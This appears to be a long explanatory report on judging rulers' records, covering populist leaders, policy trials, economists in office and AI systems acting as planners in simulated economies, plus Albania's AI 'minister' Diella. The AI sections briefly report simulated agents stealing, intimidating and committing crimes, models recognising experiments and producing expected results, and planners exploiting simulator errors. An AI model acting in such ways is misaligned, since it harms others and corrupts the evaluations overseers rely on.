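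"Populist Leaders and the Economy" defines a populist as a leader who divides society into "the people" and "the elites" and claims to be the only true representative of the people. The definition excludes economic policy, so a leader could qualify with either balanced budgets or huge deficits. The researchers searched 770 books, chapters and articles on populism for each of the 1,482 people who had led 60 countries since 1900. Only 51 qualified, including Juan Perón, Indira Gandhi, Silvio Berlusconi and Hugo Chávez. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan did not, because attacks on elites weren't central to their politics.

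After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower in the populists' countries than in the controls. That is about 0.7 percentage points less growth a year, half the difference Jones and Olken found between an average leader and one a standard deviation better. The gap opened two or three years after the populist took office. When Funke and colleagues pretended the populists had arrived five years earlier, no gap appeared in those five years. When they pretended other countries had elected them, the average gap was a quarter to a third as large.

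The most serious objection is about selection, since voters often turn to populists when the economy is already in trouble. Funke and colleagues estimate that a banking crisis raises the chance of a populist taking power by more than 40 percentage points. Their controls partly address this by matching each country's income over the previous 15 years. In the five years before the takeover, the controls also had banking crises about as often as the populists' countries (38% in both), while the donor countries as a whole had them about half as often. But voters may also choose a populist because of problems that don't yet show up in income or crises, such as a failing industry or a corrupt civil service. Those problems could make a country fare differently from its control under any leader.

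The other worry is that scholars may be quicker to call a leader populist if the economy collapsed, since they usually write about leaders after seeing how they governed. Funke and colleagues checked their list against four others. They agreed on 86% of cases with researchers who had scored leaders' speeches, which is reassuring because a later collapse doesn't change what a leader said. They agreed on only 61% and 68% of cases with two lists of Latin American populists that took economic policy into account. The main result held when they used only the leaders on other people's lists.

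The result was less robust to the choice of years. The main analysis covers populists who took office between 1946 and 2004. *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"* (Chuang, Holian and colleagues, 2024) reran a simpler test from the study, which compares growth after a populist takes office with growth at other times. Including the years from 1915 to 1945 cut the estimated loss over the first five years from 0.97 points a year to 0.43, which was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.2). The world wars and the Depression make growth in those years very noisy, so this weakens the claim that the loss holds for the whole century more than the claim about the years since 1946.

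The average is also a poor guide to any one populist. Fortunato, Singh and Pecoraro (2024), in *From Rhetoric to Reality*, used the same list and found that populists' policies varied a great deal. In most cases, the country's result fell in the worst third of results for countries with pretend populists. A leader with no effect would land there one time in three. Scores for individual leaders are also uncertain. Funke and colleagues name Bolivia's Evo Morales as one of the few populists whose countries kept growing well, but Absher and colleagues, using the same basic method, rank him worst of the four presidents they studied. In their analysis, Bolivia ended up almost $2,500 a person behind a control made mostly of El Salvador and Indonesia.

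Luck with export prices can also make a ruler's record misleading. Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner (2026), in *Lessons from Populism in Latin America*, conclude that populists there weakened institutions and the economy, but that how long they stayed in power depended on conditions abroad, especially the price of exports relative to imports. A control that matches a gas exporter's past income may include countries that import gas, and a gas price shock would then make the exporter's income diverge from the control's, whoever was president. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) covers how to diagnose and correct such errors.

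### Decisions without a comparison group

Many of a ruler's most important decisions have no usable comparison. Researchers can estimate what a war did to a country's income, but they can't use a group of similar countries to find out whether Carter should have sent the helicopters or what Iran would have done if he had waited.

A policy that affects everyone at once leaves no unaffected group for comparison. A central bank can't set one interest rate for half of a country's citizens and another for the rest. Even a policy that reaches only some people can affect the others. Suppose 1,000 unemployed people compete for 100 jobs, and a lottery gives 500 of them training. If the trained people get 70 of the jobs, researchers comparing the two groups will conclude that training raised the chance of finding work from 6% to 14%. But there are still only 100 jobs, so training everyone would not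 increase the number of people in work.

Slow effects are difficult to measure in a randomized trial because control groups rarely stay untreated. When researchers later compared children's growth in Progresa's two original groups of villages, they found no difference. The second group may have caught up after joining the programme, or the early gains may have faded. A comparison with villages that had never had the programme found lasting benefits, but those villages had not been chosen at random.

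A policy that works in one place may fail in another, so a ruler whose policies tested well in one city may have learned mostly about that city. In 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, launched a privately funded trial modelled on Mexico's programme, with about 4,800 poor families. The payments reduced poverty while they lasted but did little for most children's schooling, perhaps because nearly all of them were already in school. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses 123 randomized trials, along with large trials of messages promoting COVID-19 vaccines, to study when a nudge's results hold in other settings. It examines how motivated people already were and whether the nudge led them to substitute one action for another.

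### Credit for dropping a failure

Bloomberg ended the payments in 2010, after trying them on a small scale and finding the results disappointing. Most people would want a mayor to do this, even though it counts against him if he is judged only by how many of his policies worked.

Judging rulers only by their successes gives them a reason not to find out about their failures. Donald Campbell made this point in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). He described "trapped" administrators, who have promised that a reform will work and so can't risk an honest test. He wanted politicians to commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular reform, and to say in advance that they would try another if the first one failed.

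Suppose two rulers each have ten ideas, of which three would bring a benefit of 10 units each and seven would do 5 units of harm each. The first ruler carries out all ten and leaves the country 5 units worse off. The second tests all ten and carries out only those that pass. If the trials approve 80% of the good ideas and 2.5% of the bad ones, the expected gain is about 23 units. The second ruler's failures are better documented, however, so a newspaper that counted failed schemes might rate the first ruler higher.

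Governments shouldn't be scored only on their willingness to test policies, because that is easy to fake. A government can run trials of reminder letters while it reforms pensions on a hunch, or test a policy and then ignore the result. Thirty American cities ran 73 trials with one of the two nudge units and later adopted the tested nudge in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption, which depended most on whether the city had already been sending the kind of letter it tested.

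Officials are better judged by what they do once the results are in. By then there is an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, so a reviewer can check whether they expanded what worked, dropped what didn't, and published the results of both. An agency that runs dozens of trials could build a long enough record for this, but a president probably couldn't, and would be judged mainly on whether the agencies had the money and the freedom to report failures.

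## Advisers who took office

Most people who design, test or criticize policies never run a government. Occasionally one of them becomes head of government, often in a crisis, when a president or a party hopes that someone who has given good advice will also govern well. Two of the best-known examples are the economists Mario Monti in Italy and Manmohan Singh in India.

### Mario Monti in Italy

Monti had an impressive record when he became prime minister in November 2011. He was president of Bocconi University in Milan. As the European Union's competition commissioner from 1999 to 2004, he blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell and fined Microsoft €497 million. But in 2002 a European court overturned three of the Commission's merger vetoes because it found the analysis behind them inadequate.

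Monti became prime minister because of a panic in the bond market. On 9 November 2011 Italy's ten-year borrowing cost passed 7%, and three days later his predecessor, Silvio Berlusconi, resigned. Italy's president asked Monti, who had never stood for election, to form a government. The lower house approved it by 556 votes to 61. Monti's cabinet contained no elected politicians, and within weeks it had raised the pension age and brought back a property tax on family homes.

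Italy kept access to the bond market under Monti, and its borrowing cost was about 4.5% by the end of 2012. But the economy shrank by almost 3% that year, and unemployment rose from about 9% to more than 11%. Monti resigned in December, after 13 months in office, when Berlusconi's party withdrew its support. Monti's coalition came fourth in the election that followed, with less than 11% of the vote.

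Comparing Italy with Spain gives a rough idea of how much of the fall in Italy's borrowing costs was due to Monti. Italy was paying about one and a half percentage points more than Spain just before he took over, and about one point less by late July 2012. Monti's reforms and reputation probably explain part of that change, but Spain's banks had needed a rescue by then, which made Italy look better. After July, borrowing costs fell in both countries, mainly because Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, had promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The recession was also mostly due to causes outside Monti's control, although his tax increases probably deepened it.

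Expertise didn't prevent technical mistakes. In December 2011 the government expected the economy to shrink by only 0.4% in 2012. The pension reform left many people who had agreed to retire early without a salary or a pension. The minister responsible, Elsa Fornero, an academic expert on pensions, put their number at 65,000, while the state pension agency estimated about 390,000.

An Italian who studied Monti's record in 2011 could have inferred that he understood European economic policy and that investors would trust him. The record offered much less evidence about whether he could keep rival parties together, and none about whether he could win votes.

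Draghi later became prime minister himself, from February 2021 to October 2022. Again, a president had chosen an economist whom nearly every large party agreed to support. The economy grew by about 9% in 2021, but it had shrunk by about 9% in 2020, so it was still slightly smaller than before the pandemic. Draghi had run Italy's treasury for ten years and then two central banks, yet his coalition also collapsed, after 17 months.

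### Manmohan Singh in India

Singh had spent two decades advising governments when he became India's finance minister in June 1991. He had been chief economic adviser, governor of the central bank and deputy chairman of the Planning Commission. In a 1964 book based on his Oxford thesis, he had argued that India's own policies were holding back its exports. But he had also helped run the system of licences and import controls that he would soon dismantle. An Indian who read this record in 1991 could have inferred that Singh understood the crisis and knew how the ministries worked, but would have had trouble predicting that he would make radical reforms.

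India then had enough foreign currency for about two weeks of imports. Singh devalued the rupee by nearly a fifth in July and cut import tariffs, while the prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, abolished most industrial licences. Foreign currency reserves rose from about $1 billion to about $15 billion by March 1994. Growth recovered from about 1% in 1991–92 to about 7% by the middle of the decade.

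Singh had a lot of help with the reforms he is often credited with. The International Monetary Fund was lending India money on condition that it reform, and officials had drafted a reform plan the year before. Growth had also been above 5% in the 1980s. *Going beyond heroic leaders in development* argues that the heroes of such stories are shaped by their circumstances at least as much as they shape them. Rao's first choice for finance minister was I. G. Patel, also an economist and former central bank governor, who declined. Patel would probably have done much the same, so the choice of Singh may not have mattered, even if the reforms mattered enormously.

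Singh's expertise probably helped most with speed and execution. He knew the plan and the people who would carry it out, and the government made its main changes within about five weeks.

Manmohan Singh became prime minister in 2004 because Sonia Gandhi, whose Congress party had won the election, turned the job down and chose him. Voters could now judge him by his five years as finance minister, which were better evidence than his advisory work. But he had lost the only time he ran for the lower house, and he had never led a coalition.

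India's economy grew by roughly 7% a year during Manmohan Singh's ten years as prime minister, though the figure depends on which official series is used. The early years coincided with a worldwide boom. Later, consumer prices rose by about 10% a year, growth slowed, and allegations of corruption damaged the government. His Congress party won 206 of 543 seats in 2009 and 44 in 2014.

Even ten years is too short a time to tell how much of the growth was due to Singh. Suppose India grew 2 percentage points a year faster than its region and its own history would suggest. Based on Easterly and Pennings's averages for democracies, the best estimate of his contribution would be 1.1 points, with a 95% range from −0.2 to 2.5.

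### Leaders' education and growth

Two careers can't show whether experts generally govern well. Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011) applied Jones and Olken's method to data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004 to examine how growth changed after a leader left office because of natural death or terminal illness. According to the main result, quoted in Roving Bandit's *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), growth fell by 0.713 percentage points when the departing leader had a postgraduate degree and by 0.05 points when the leader had none.

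Leaders' education wasn't randomly assigned, even though the timing of their departures was close to random. Countries that choose leaders with doctorates may have stronger parties or better civil services, and leaders with doctorates may come from richer families. The gap of about 0.66 points is also small compared with the noise in growth. If growth is as noisy as in Jones and Olken's data, clearly distinguishing a gap that size from chance would take about 260 departures of each kind, unless the analysis can explain some of the noise.

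Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu disputed the conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They used changes of national leader that happened by chance, close elections to the US Congress, and random corruption audits of Brazilian towns. Politicians with college degrees did about as well as those without, or worse. They didn't produce more prosperity, pass more bills or win more votes, and they were no less corrupt. Both studies could be right, because a postgraduate degree is much rarer than a college degree and may indicate something different. But it is hard to see why education should help only at the postgraduate level.

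Other evidence from local politics is mixed. In Indian constituencies where a graduate narrowly won a seat in the state assembly, night-time light grew about 3 percentage points faster a year than in those where a graduate narrowly lost. In Brazil, highly educated mayors who narrowly won made different spending choices but got no better results, and growth may have suffered.

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether a leader's training in economics improves economic outcomes. Anil Hira compared leaders of major countries over four decades and could not conclude that it did, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Should economists rule the world?* (2007). Brown (2017), in *Economic Leadership and Growth*, did find a benefit, using data on 1,681 heads of government in 146 economies. Brown looked at elections won by a margin of 2% or less in which only one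 of the two leading candidates had studied economics. Growth rose by 1.53 points in the first year when that candidate won and fell by 1.24 when the other did.

That makes a gap of 2.77 points, nearly twice what Jones and Olken estimated for a leader one standard deviation above average. It is hard to believe that studying economics has so large an effect, and Brown's simpler comparison of leader changes gave an effect of only about one point. Using close elections also has a weakness, because the candidates may differ in other ways even if luck decides which one wins. For example, an economist who ties with a more charming rival may have a better party organization, which could also help in government.

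Brown's explanation is interesting even if the number is too high. Investment seems to rise early because investors expect an economist to cut the top rate of income tax. The published version, *Economic leadership and growth* (2020), gives the same explanation. If it is correct, some of the benefit comes from the leader's reputation, before the leader has shown any skill in office. Monti's reputation probably helped him in a similar way in the bond market.

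In *The wise, the politician, and the strongman*, Peveri (2022) asked whether scholars make good rulers. The study divided 1,000 rulers between 1931 and 2010 into military leaders, academics and politicians. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Peveri judged them on six indicators of governance. Politicians who had already held important offices tended to do well, and military leaders did badly. Academics had no significant effect on average.

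These associations may not be causal, since countries often get military rulers when they are already in trouble. The result for academics may also combine some very good rulers with some very bad ones. Still, it does not support the idea that a scholarly career is good preparation for power. Peveri also warns against using education to measure politicians' quality, or growth to measure their performance, as much of the earlier research did.

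### Why good advice may not lead to good government

Someone else has to approve an adviser's ideas before they take effect. If an adviser proposes 20 policies, half of them good, and a sensible minister accepts eight of the ten good ones and two of the ten bad ones, 80% of the policies that go ahead succeed. If the adviser takes over and carries out all 20, the success rate falls to 50%. A good minister can therefore make a mediocre adviser look excellent, and a nervous one can do the reverse. In July 1991 Rao had second thoughts and asked Singh to stop the second stage of the devaluation, but the central bank had already carried it out.

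Advisers can also stay silent on subjects they know little about, while prime ministers have to deal with whatever comes up. In February 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker shot dead two Indian fishermen, and Monti and Singh became opponents in a dispute over which country should try the marines. Neither man's work in economics had prepared him for this. In March 2013 Monti's government announced that the marines, who were home on leave, would not return to India, but it sent them back less than two weeks later, and the foreign minister resigned in protest.

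An adviser doesn't need a majority to recommend a policy. Economists had long recommended letting foreign supermarkets into India, and Singh's cabinet approved the idea in November 2011. It suspended the plan two weeks later because a coalition partner objected. When the government went ahead the following year, the partner left the coalition. Nobody would blame the partner's departure on an economist who had recommended the policy, but a prime minister has to decide whether the policy is worth losing an ally.

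Power also changes people's incentives. Monti had said he wouldn't run for office, but he led a coalition into the 2013 election and promised to cut the property tax he had brought back. He may have had good economic reasons for the promise, but he also had votes to gain from it, which he wouldn't have had as a professor at Bocconi.

Feedback gets worse as well. Colleagues can tell a professor that an argument is wrong at little cost to themselves, while officials who say so to a prime minister may damage their careers. Prime ministers also depend on ministers who have their own interests. In 2007 Singh wrote to his telecoms minister, who belonged to an allied party, asking for a fair and transparent process for awarding licences. Two months later the minister sold them at 2001 prices, which led to the largest scandal of Singh's time in office. (A trial court acquitted the minister in 2017.)

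An advisory record is still some evidence of how well a person would govern. Suppose an adviser understands policy two standard deviations better than the typical leader, and the correlation between understanding policy and governing well is 0.3. We should then expect the adviser to govern 0.6 standard deviations better than average, with about a 74% chance of governing better than the typical leader. If the correlation is only 0.1, that chance falls to 58%. Nobody has measured this correlation for heads of government, so voters have to guess how well an advisory record predicts performance in office.

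### Promotion in steps

Giving people power gradually, through posts that each test some of the skills the next one needs, reduces guesswork. Shi, Xi and Yao (2022) offer evidence for this in *Varieties of Experiences*, using data from 135 countries between 1950 and 2010. They counted how many of seven kinds of public post each leader had held before taking power: deputy leader, minister, legislator, local governor, party leader, central government official, and member of the military or intelligence services.

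Their theory is that people learn most in their first years in a post. If the value of experience in each post rises with the square root of the years spent there, nine years as a legislator would be worth 3 units, while three years each as a legislator, minister and governor would be worth 5.2. The data fit this theory. Each additional kind of post was associated with 0.353 percentage points more growth a year, but the total number of years in public service made no difference. Experience in the private sector didn't help either.

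Leaders with varied careers might just come from better-run countries, so Shi and colleagues compared leaders within the same country and ran two further tests. Politicians born far from the capital often have to hold more regional posts on their way up, and the first test used this difference. The second used elections decided by less than 5% of the vote. Both supported the main result, but neither is conclusive. Leaders from remote regions may govern differently for other reasons, for instance by building more roads there, and the close-election test has the same weakness as the one in Brown's study. The effect also looks too large. Three more kinds of post would add almost 1.1 percentage points of growth a year, about 70% of what Jones and Olken found for a leader one standard deviation above average.

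Even so, the result fits Peveri's finding about experienced politicians. Early posts may teach people to govern, or they may expose those who can't. The difference needn't concern voters choosing between two candidates, but it matters to anyone designing officials' career paths. If the benefit comes from removing poor performers, moving every promising official through six posts without dismissing any would achieve little.

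Long experience in office does not always predict success as a ruler. James Buchanan had been a congressman, a senator, an ambassador and secretary of state before he became one of the lowest-ranked American presidents. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, one of the highest-ranked, had served in the Illinois legislature and spent a single term in Congress. Promotion can also reward the wrong skill, as it did when Chinese provinces promoted mayors who misreported population growth.

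The steps are most informative when the lower post includes the difficult parts of the higher one. As finance minister, Singh had to defend his budget to an angry party, and he reduced a 40% increase in fertilizer prices to 30% to get it through. This was evidence of his political judgement that 20 years of memos could not provide. But Rao held the government together, so Singh, though a successful finance minister, became prime minister without having shown that he could do the same.

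## AI policymakers in simulated economies

An AI system can face the same simulated crisis thousands of times, while a head of government faces each real crisis only once. IARPA scored forecasters by rerunning simulations with one decision changed, and other researchers now use simulations to test AI systems that make the decisions. These tests produce a long record with no confounding, but they only measure how well a system governs a simulation.

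### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates a small economy in which four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others, and all want coins but dislike work. A simulated government, the "planner", sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. It shares the revenue equally among the workers.

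The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that bring more reward become more likely. The workers started out knowing nothing about their economy. Those with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while skilled workers learned to buy materials and build. Training a planner at the same time is difficult because each new tax changes which actions bring the most reward, and a good tax may look bad until the workers adjust to it. The researchers therefore introduced taxes gradually and set them largely at random at first. The planner began to optimize them only after the workers had experienced many tax schedules.

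Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simpler economy where each worker made one choice, the planner found almost the same rates as the formula. In the house-building economy, the planner's score for equality multiplied by productivity was about 12% higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. On a measure of the workers' wellbeing that gave more weight to the poor, the gains were 8% and 2%.

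The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder reduced demand for wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income even though the tax didn't apply to them.

This is a useful finding about the formula, but the planner's own taxes would be hard to defend in an election. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that the planner's rates were above 50% at all income levels and reached 80% on lower incomes. One of them, David Parkes, had worked on the AI Economist. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to the real world. A follow-up that used real data, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also does not endorse its policies for actual use.

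### Language models as taxpayers

Later researchers replaced the workers with large language models, which have learned a good deal about human behaviour from text. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model as the planner.

| | LLM Economist | TaxAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated citizens | 100 workers with incomes and biographies based on US census data | 50 households, followed for 120 months |
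| What they choose | Weekly working hours | How much to work and spend |
| What the planner controls | Tax rates in seven brackets | Tax rates in seven brackets |
| What it is scored on | Workers' wellbeing, with more weight for the poor | Equality multiplied by average wealth |
| Result against the Saez formula | About 10% worse | Better after about 40 months |

One of the workers in the LLM Economist is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success. For the workers and the planner to learn, the researchers add the results of earlier choices to the text that the model reads before its next choice, and the underlying model stays the same.

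The LLM Economist's planner raised welfare by 93% compared with the actual US tax schedule, while a schedule labelled "Saez" raised it by 114%. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the planner as improving on Saez. Karten and colleagues found the Saez schedule by searching for improvements near the planner's solution. Its higher result therefore shows that the planner missed better taxes, but not that the Saez formula would have produced them without that starting point.

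Even the 93% figure needs careful interpretation, because a language model determined whether each worker in that experiment was satisfied with the tax system, and dissatisfaction could halve a worker's wellbeing. Satisfying everyone could therefore roughly double welfare without making anyone richer.

TaxAgent did about as well as the Saez formula and the US tax schedule for the first 40 months, then did better than both. In its simulation, having no taxes led to the lowest productivity of the four systems tested, whereas in the AI Economist's simulation it always led to the highest. The two studies measure productivity differently, TaxAgent's as average wealth and the AI Economist's as total income, but a finance minister who asked whether abolishing taxes would make the country richer would still get opposite answers from them.

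### Simulated mayors and self-governing towns

Researchers have also tested language models on other kinds of government. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) made OpenAI's GPT-5 nano the mayor of a simulated city of one million people. Every week for most of a year, the model received the latest case numbers and decided how far to restrict businesses. The researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times.

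In the simpler of two simulated cities, giving the AI mayor a paragraph about how epidemics spread cut total cases by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten mayors who had all read the paragraph cut cases by about half, but averaging the decisions of ten who hadn't read it increased cases by about a third.

The paragraph matched the way the researchers had programmed the epidemic, so the mayor received a correct account of how the world worked, which real mayors in early 2020 did not have. The researchers also told the mayor to balance health against the economy, but they measured success mainly by the number of cases, so a mayor who closed every business for the whole year would have scored very well.

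In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let five simulated towns govern themselves for 15 days. Each town had ten inhabitants, who could change the rules with a 70% vote. Four towns each ran on a single company's model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. Anthropic's Claude produced the safest town, according to Angelo (2026) in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, while the inhabitants of the town run by xAI's Grok committed more than 180 crimes and died out within four days. DigiconAsia reports that Claude agents began to steal and intimidate others in the mixed town, although they behaved well in the town where every agent ran on Claude.

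These differences are large, but each town ran only once. A second Grok town might have survived, just as a country might have grown faster under the same leader with better luck. Rerunning the towns would show how much of the difference was luck.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past data can be a poor guide to a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose builders have always earned 100 coins a year, and a government introduces a tax of 60% on the first 100 coins of yearly income and 20% on anything above that. Based on past incomes, the government would expect each builder to pay 120 coins over two years. But a builder who does two years' work in the first year, earning 200 coins then and nothing in the second, pays only 80.

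The AI Economist's simulated workers learned on their own to shift income between years to pay less tax. Zheng and colleagues therefore say that their method isn't subject to the Lucas critique. This holds for the responses that the simulation allows, but the workers couldn't hide income, move abroad or campaign against the government. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage depends on people not responding in ways that the simulation leaves out.

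Language models know about tax evasion and emigration, but they learned about them from text written under past policies. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), the models are also fixed during a simulation, so they don't acquire lasting new skills or strategies. A new kind of tax might lead people to avoid it in ways nobody has written about. Karten and colleagues suggest that letting workers vote for a new planner reduces the problem, because the rules can then change with the economy. Voting makes the simulated politics more realistic, but it doesn't make the simulated taxpayers better at inventing ways to avoid tax.

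### Citizens who don't spend

Simulated citizens can also get ordinary behaviour wrong. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a tourist district in Nepal where 100 language-model agents lived and worked. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, businesses took in 4.6 times as much money, but wages hardly changed and owners changed only about 0.3% of prices.

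The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. The agents spent 3–4% of the money, while people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the agents had 13 days and studies of people usually cover months. But the difference would matter a great deal to a government planning a stimulus. If every rupee spent becomes someone else's income, a 5,000-rupee grant eventually leads to about 2,700 rupees of spending when people spend 35% of what they receive, and about 210 when they spend 4%.

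Regmi and colleagues used small open models, and better ones may behave more like people. But every outcome they measured changed when they replaced one model with another, so a planner's record could depend on which company's model simulates the citizens.

The problem is worse when the planner and the citizens are the same model, as in the LLM Economist. If the model wrongly predicts that entrepreneurs stop working when taxes rise, the planner will avoid such taxes, and the simulation won't expose the error because the simulated entrepreneurs will behave as predicted. Wang and colleagues found that TaxAgent still outperformed the alternatives with a second language model, which is reassuring. A fuller check would test each planner with citizens from several unrelated models, and with real people where possible.

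Models that recognise an experiment may also produce the result they think is expected. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), updated in September 2026, reviewed 576 social simulations. Leading models could identify a simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and about half of the prompts constrained the agents in ways that predetermined the result. In reruns of five well-known kinds of experiment without these flaws, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed. The recognition rate was 50.8% in a smaller pilot review with older models, so more capable models may behave less naturally as simulated citizens.

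### Exploiting the simulator and choosing the goal

A planner that searches for the best policy will tend to choose one that the simulator overrates. If 1,000 tax schedules would all work equally well in reality, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by 5%, the best-looking schedule will seem about 16% better than average purely because of errors in its favour. Running the simulation again won't help if the errors are built into its rules. In the simulated Nepalese town, for example, a planner might conclude that it could hand out any amount of money without raising prices.

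A planner can also do exactly what its designers asked and still govern badly. Scoring an economy by multiplying equality by productivity involves a moral judgement, even though it looks neutral. An economy with an equality of 0.5 and an output of 1,000 scores 500, while one with an equality of 0.8 and an output of 650 scores 520. A planner maximizing this score would choose the second economy, but many voters would refuse to give up 35% of output for more equality.

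The choice of goal also affected the AI Economist's results. The Saez formula always beat the US tax schedule on weighted wellbeing, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. TaxAgent's score ignored inflation, which settled at about 8%. Wang and colleagues call this healthy compared with the volatile inflation without taxes, but it would be a failure for a central bank with a 2% target.

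### Checking simulations against real policies

Most studies that use language models to imitate people don't test whether they predict real-world behaviour, according to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026). Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) introduced a test of such predictions in *GPS-BENCH*. It contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other policies, mostly about AI, and human annotators have coded 679 cases using public records such as lobbying disclosures and company filings. The researchers give a model the information available before a decision and ask whether the policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. They test only on policies from 2024 onwards.

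Le and colleagues tested how well the model predicted whether a policy would pass. They averaged its accuracy on policies that passed and on those that failed, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.80 from the policy's text alone and 0.89 when it was also given the events leading up to the policy. A simple rule based only on where the policy came from scored 0.86, so most of the model's apparent political insight came from knowing which governments tend to pass policies.

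More surprisingly, simulating a society of agents was a worse way to predict who gained and lost than asking one model. A single model that considered everyone together scored 0.77 out of 1 on the direction of the effects. Separate agents, each playing one affected party, scored 0.65, or 0.70 after exchanging messages for three rounds. The agents did produce details that a single forecast lacks. In one case, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on a US research programme. Both companies did contribute, but separately, through the government.

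In a separate comparison, training on past policies raised a small model's score from 0.60 to 0.72 for identifying who gained and lost.

GPS-Bench is a big improvement on judging simulations by whether they look plausible, but it tests predictions about policies rather than the ability to choose good ones. People also assign its labels for help and harm by reading the evidence. A company may do well after a new law for other reasons, so these labels are less reliable than the results of a randomized trial.

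A stronger test would use reforms for which researchers have used a lottery to measure the effects, as they did for Progresa. The simulator would receive only data from before the reform and predict the difference in outcomes between places that got it and places that didn't. It should do better than a simple guess based on similar programmes and rank competing reforms correctly. Progresa is probably in language models' training data, so the reforms would have to be new. Le and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by recording 68 predictions about pending measures, which they plan to score after the US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

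### Trying policies on a small scale

Some AI-designed rules have already worked on real people in small games. In a game described by Tacchetti and colleagues, four players receive different numbers of coins and decide how much to put into a shared fund, which an AI system then divides among them. The system learned its rule from simulated players that imitated real ones, and the researchers then tried the rule on new people. It rewarded players for the share of their own coins they gave, and paid very little to those who gave less than about half. Players preferred it to rules the researchers had devised and to those of people who divided the fund in the AI's place. So a policy learned in simulation can work on real people, at least when the simulation copies how people play the same game.

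Governments could go further with policy sandboxes, which are small, supervised trials of new rules or products. In the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016, companies can test new services on a limited number of real customers. A city could let an AI system set parking charges in 20 districts chosen by lottery, with a maximum price and an official who can overrule it. If the system recorded its predictions first, the trial would test its simulator as well as its prices. But drivers could distort the results by parking in the next district to avoid a high charge, and small trials can't reproduce a banking crisis.

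## What certifying an AI for governing authority would require

Albania has already put an AI system in its government, at least in name. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would become minister for public procurement, or government purchasing. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible".

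### Diella's powers and its record

Diella, Albania's virtual minister, formally has no powers of its own. The presidential decree that appointed Rama prime minister made him responsible for setting up and running Diella, and the later decree naming his 16 ministers left Diella out, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Albania's constitution also requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, as DW points out.

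Under the Albanian Government's plan, Diella will collect data about bidders from more than 40 public registries, so that firms no longer have to gather paperwork and officials can't tamper with it. The plan leaves the final decision to a commission of officials, who will use the information Diella provides. This could give Diella a lot of influence without formal power, because a commission that gets all its information from one system has little basis for disagreeing with it.

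Diella has almost no public record to judge it by. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions, and the government had not disclosed its training data, its code or who supervised it. In May 2026 Brojka argued in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the country's ambition had outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needed. In November 2026 Rama was still describing procurement run entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later he presented a new purchasing system in which AI will analyse risks, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). By early December the government had apparently published no list of tenders showing what Diella recommended and how the contracts turned out.

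Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the tenders don't include Diella's development, and by August prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. A certificate for Diella would also have to cover the people who maintain the model and the registries, because they can change what the commission sees. The case isn't evidence that the software itself is faulty.

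### Stating the task and the alternative

A certificate that an AI system "can govern" would mean very little, because nobody could say what would show it to be false. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit about which ones it covers.

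A testable claim about Diella might be that it checks bids for road repairs worth less than €1 million and misjudges no more than one in 200. "Incorruptible" is too vague to test. An official can rig a tender by writing requirements that only one firm meets, and a system that applies those requirements perfectly will give that firm the contract.

The conditions in which a system is used matter as much as the task it performs. In 2001 cancer patients in Panama died of radiation overdoses after treatment-planning software miscalculated their doses. The US Food and Drug Administration had certified the software, but hospital staff had entered data in a way its designers didn't expect.

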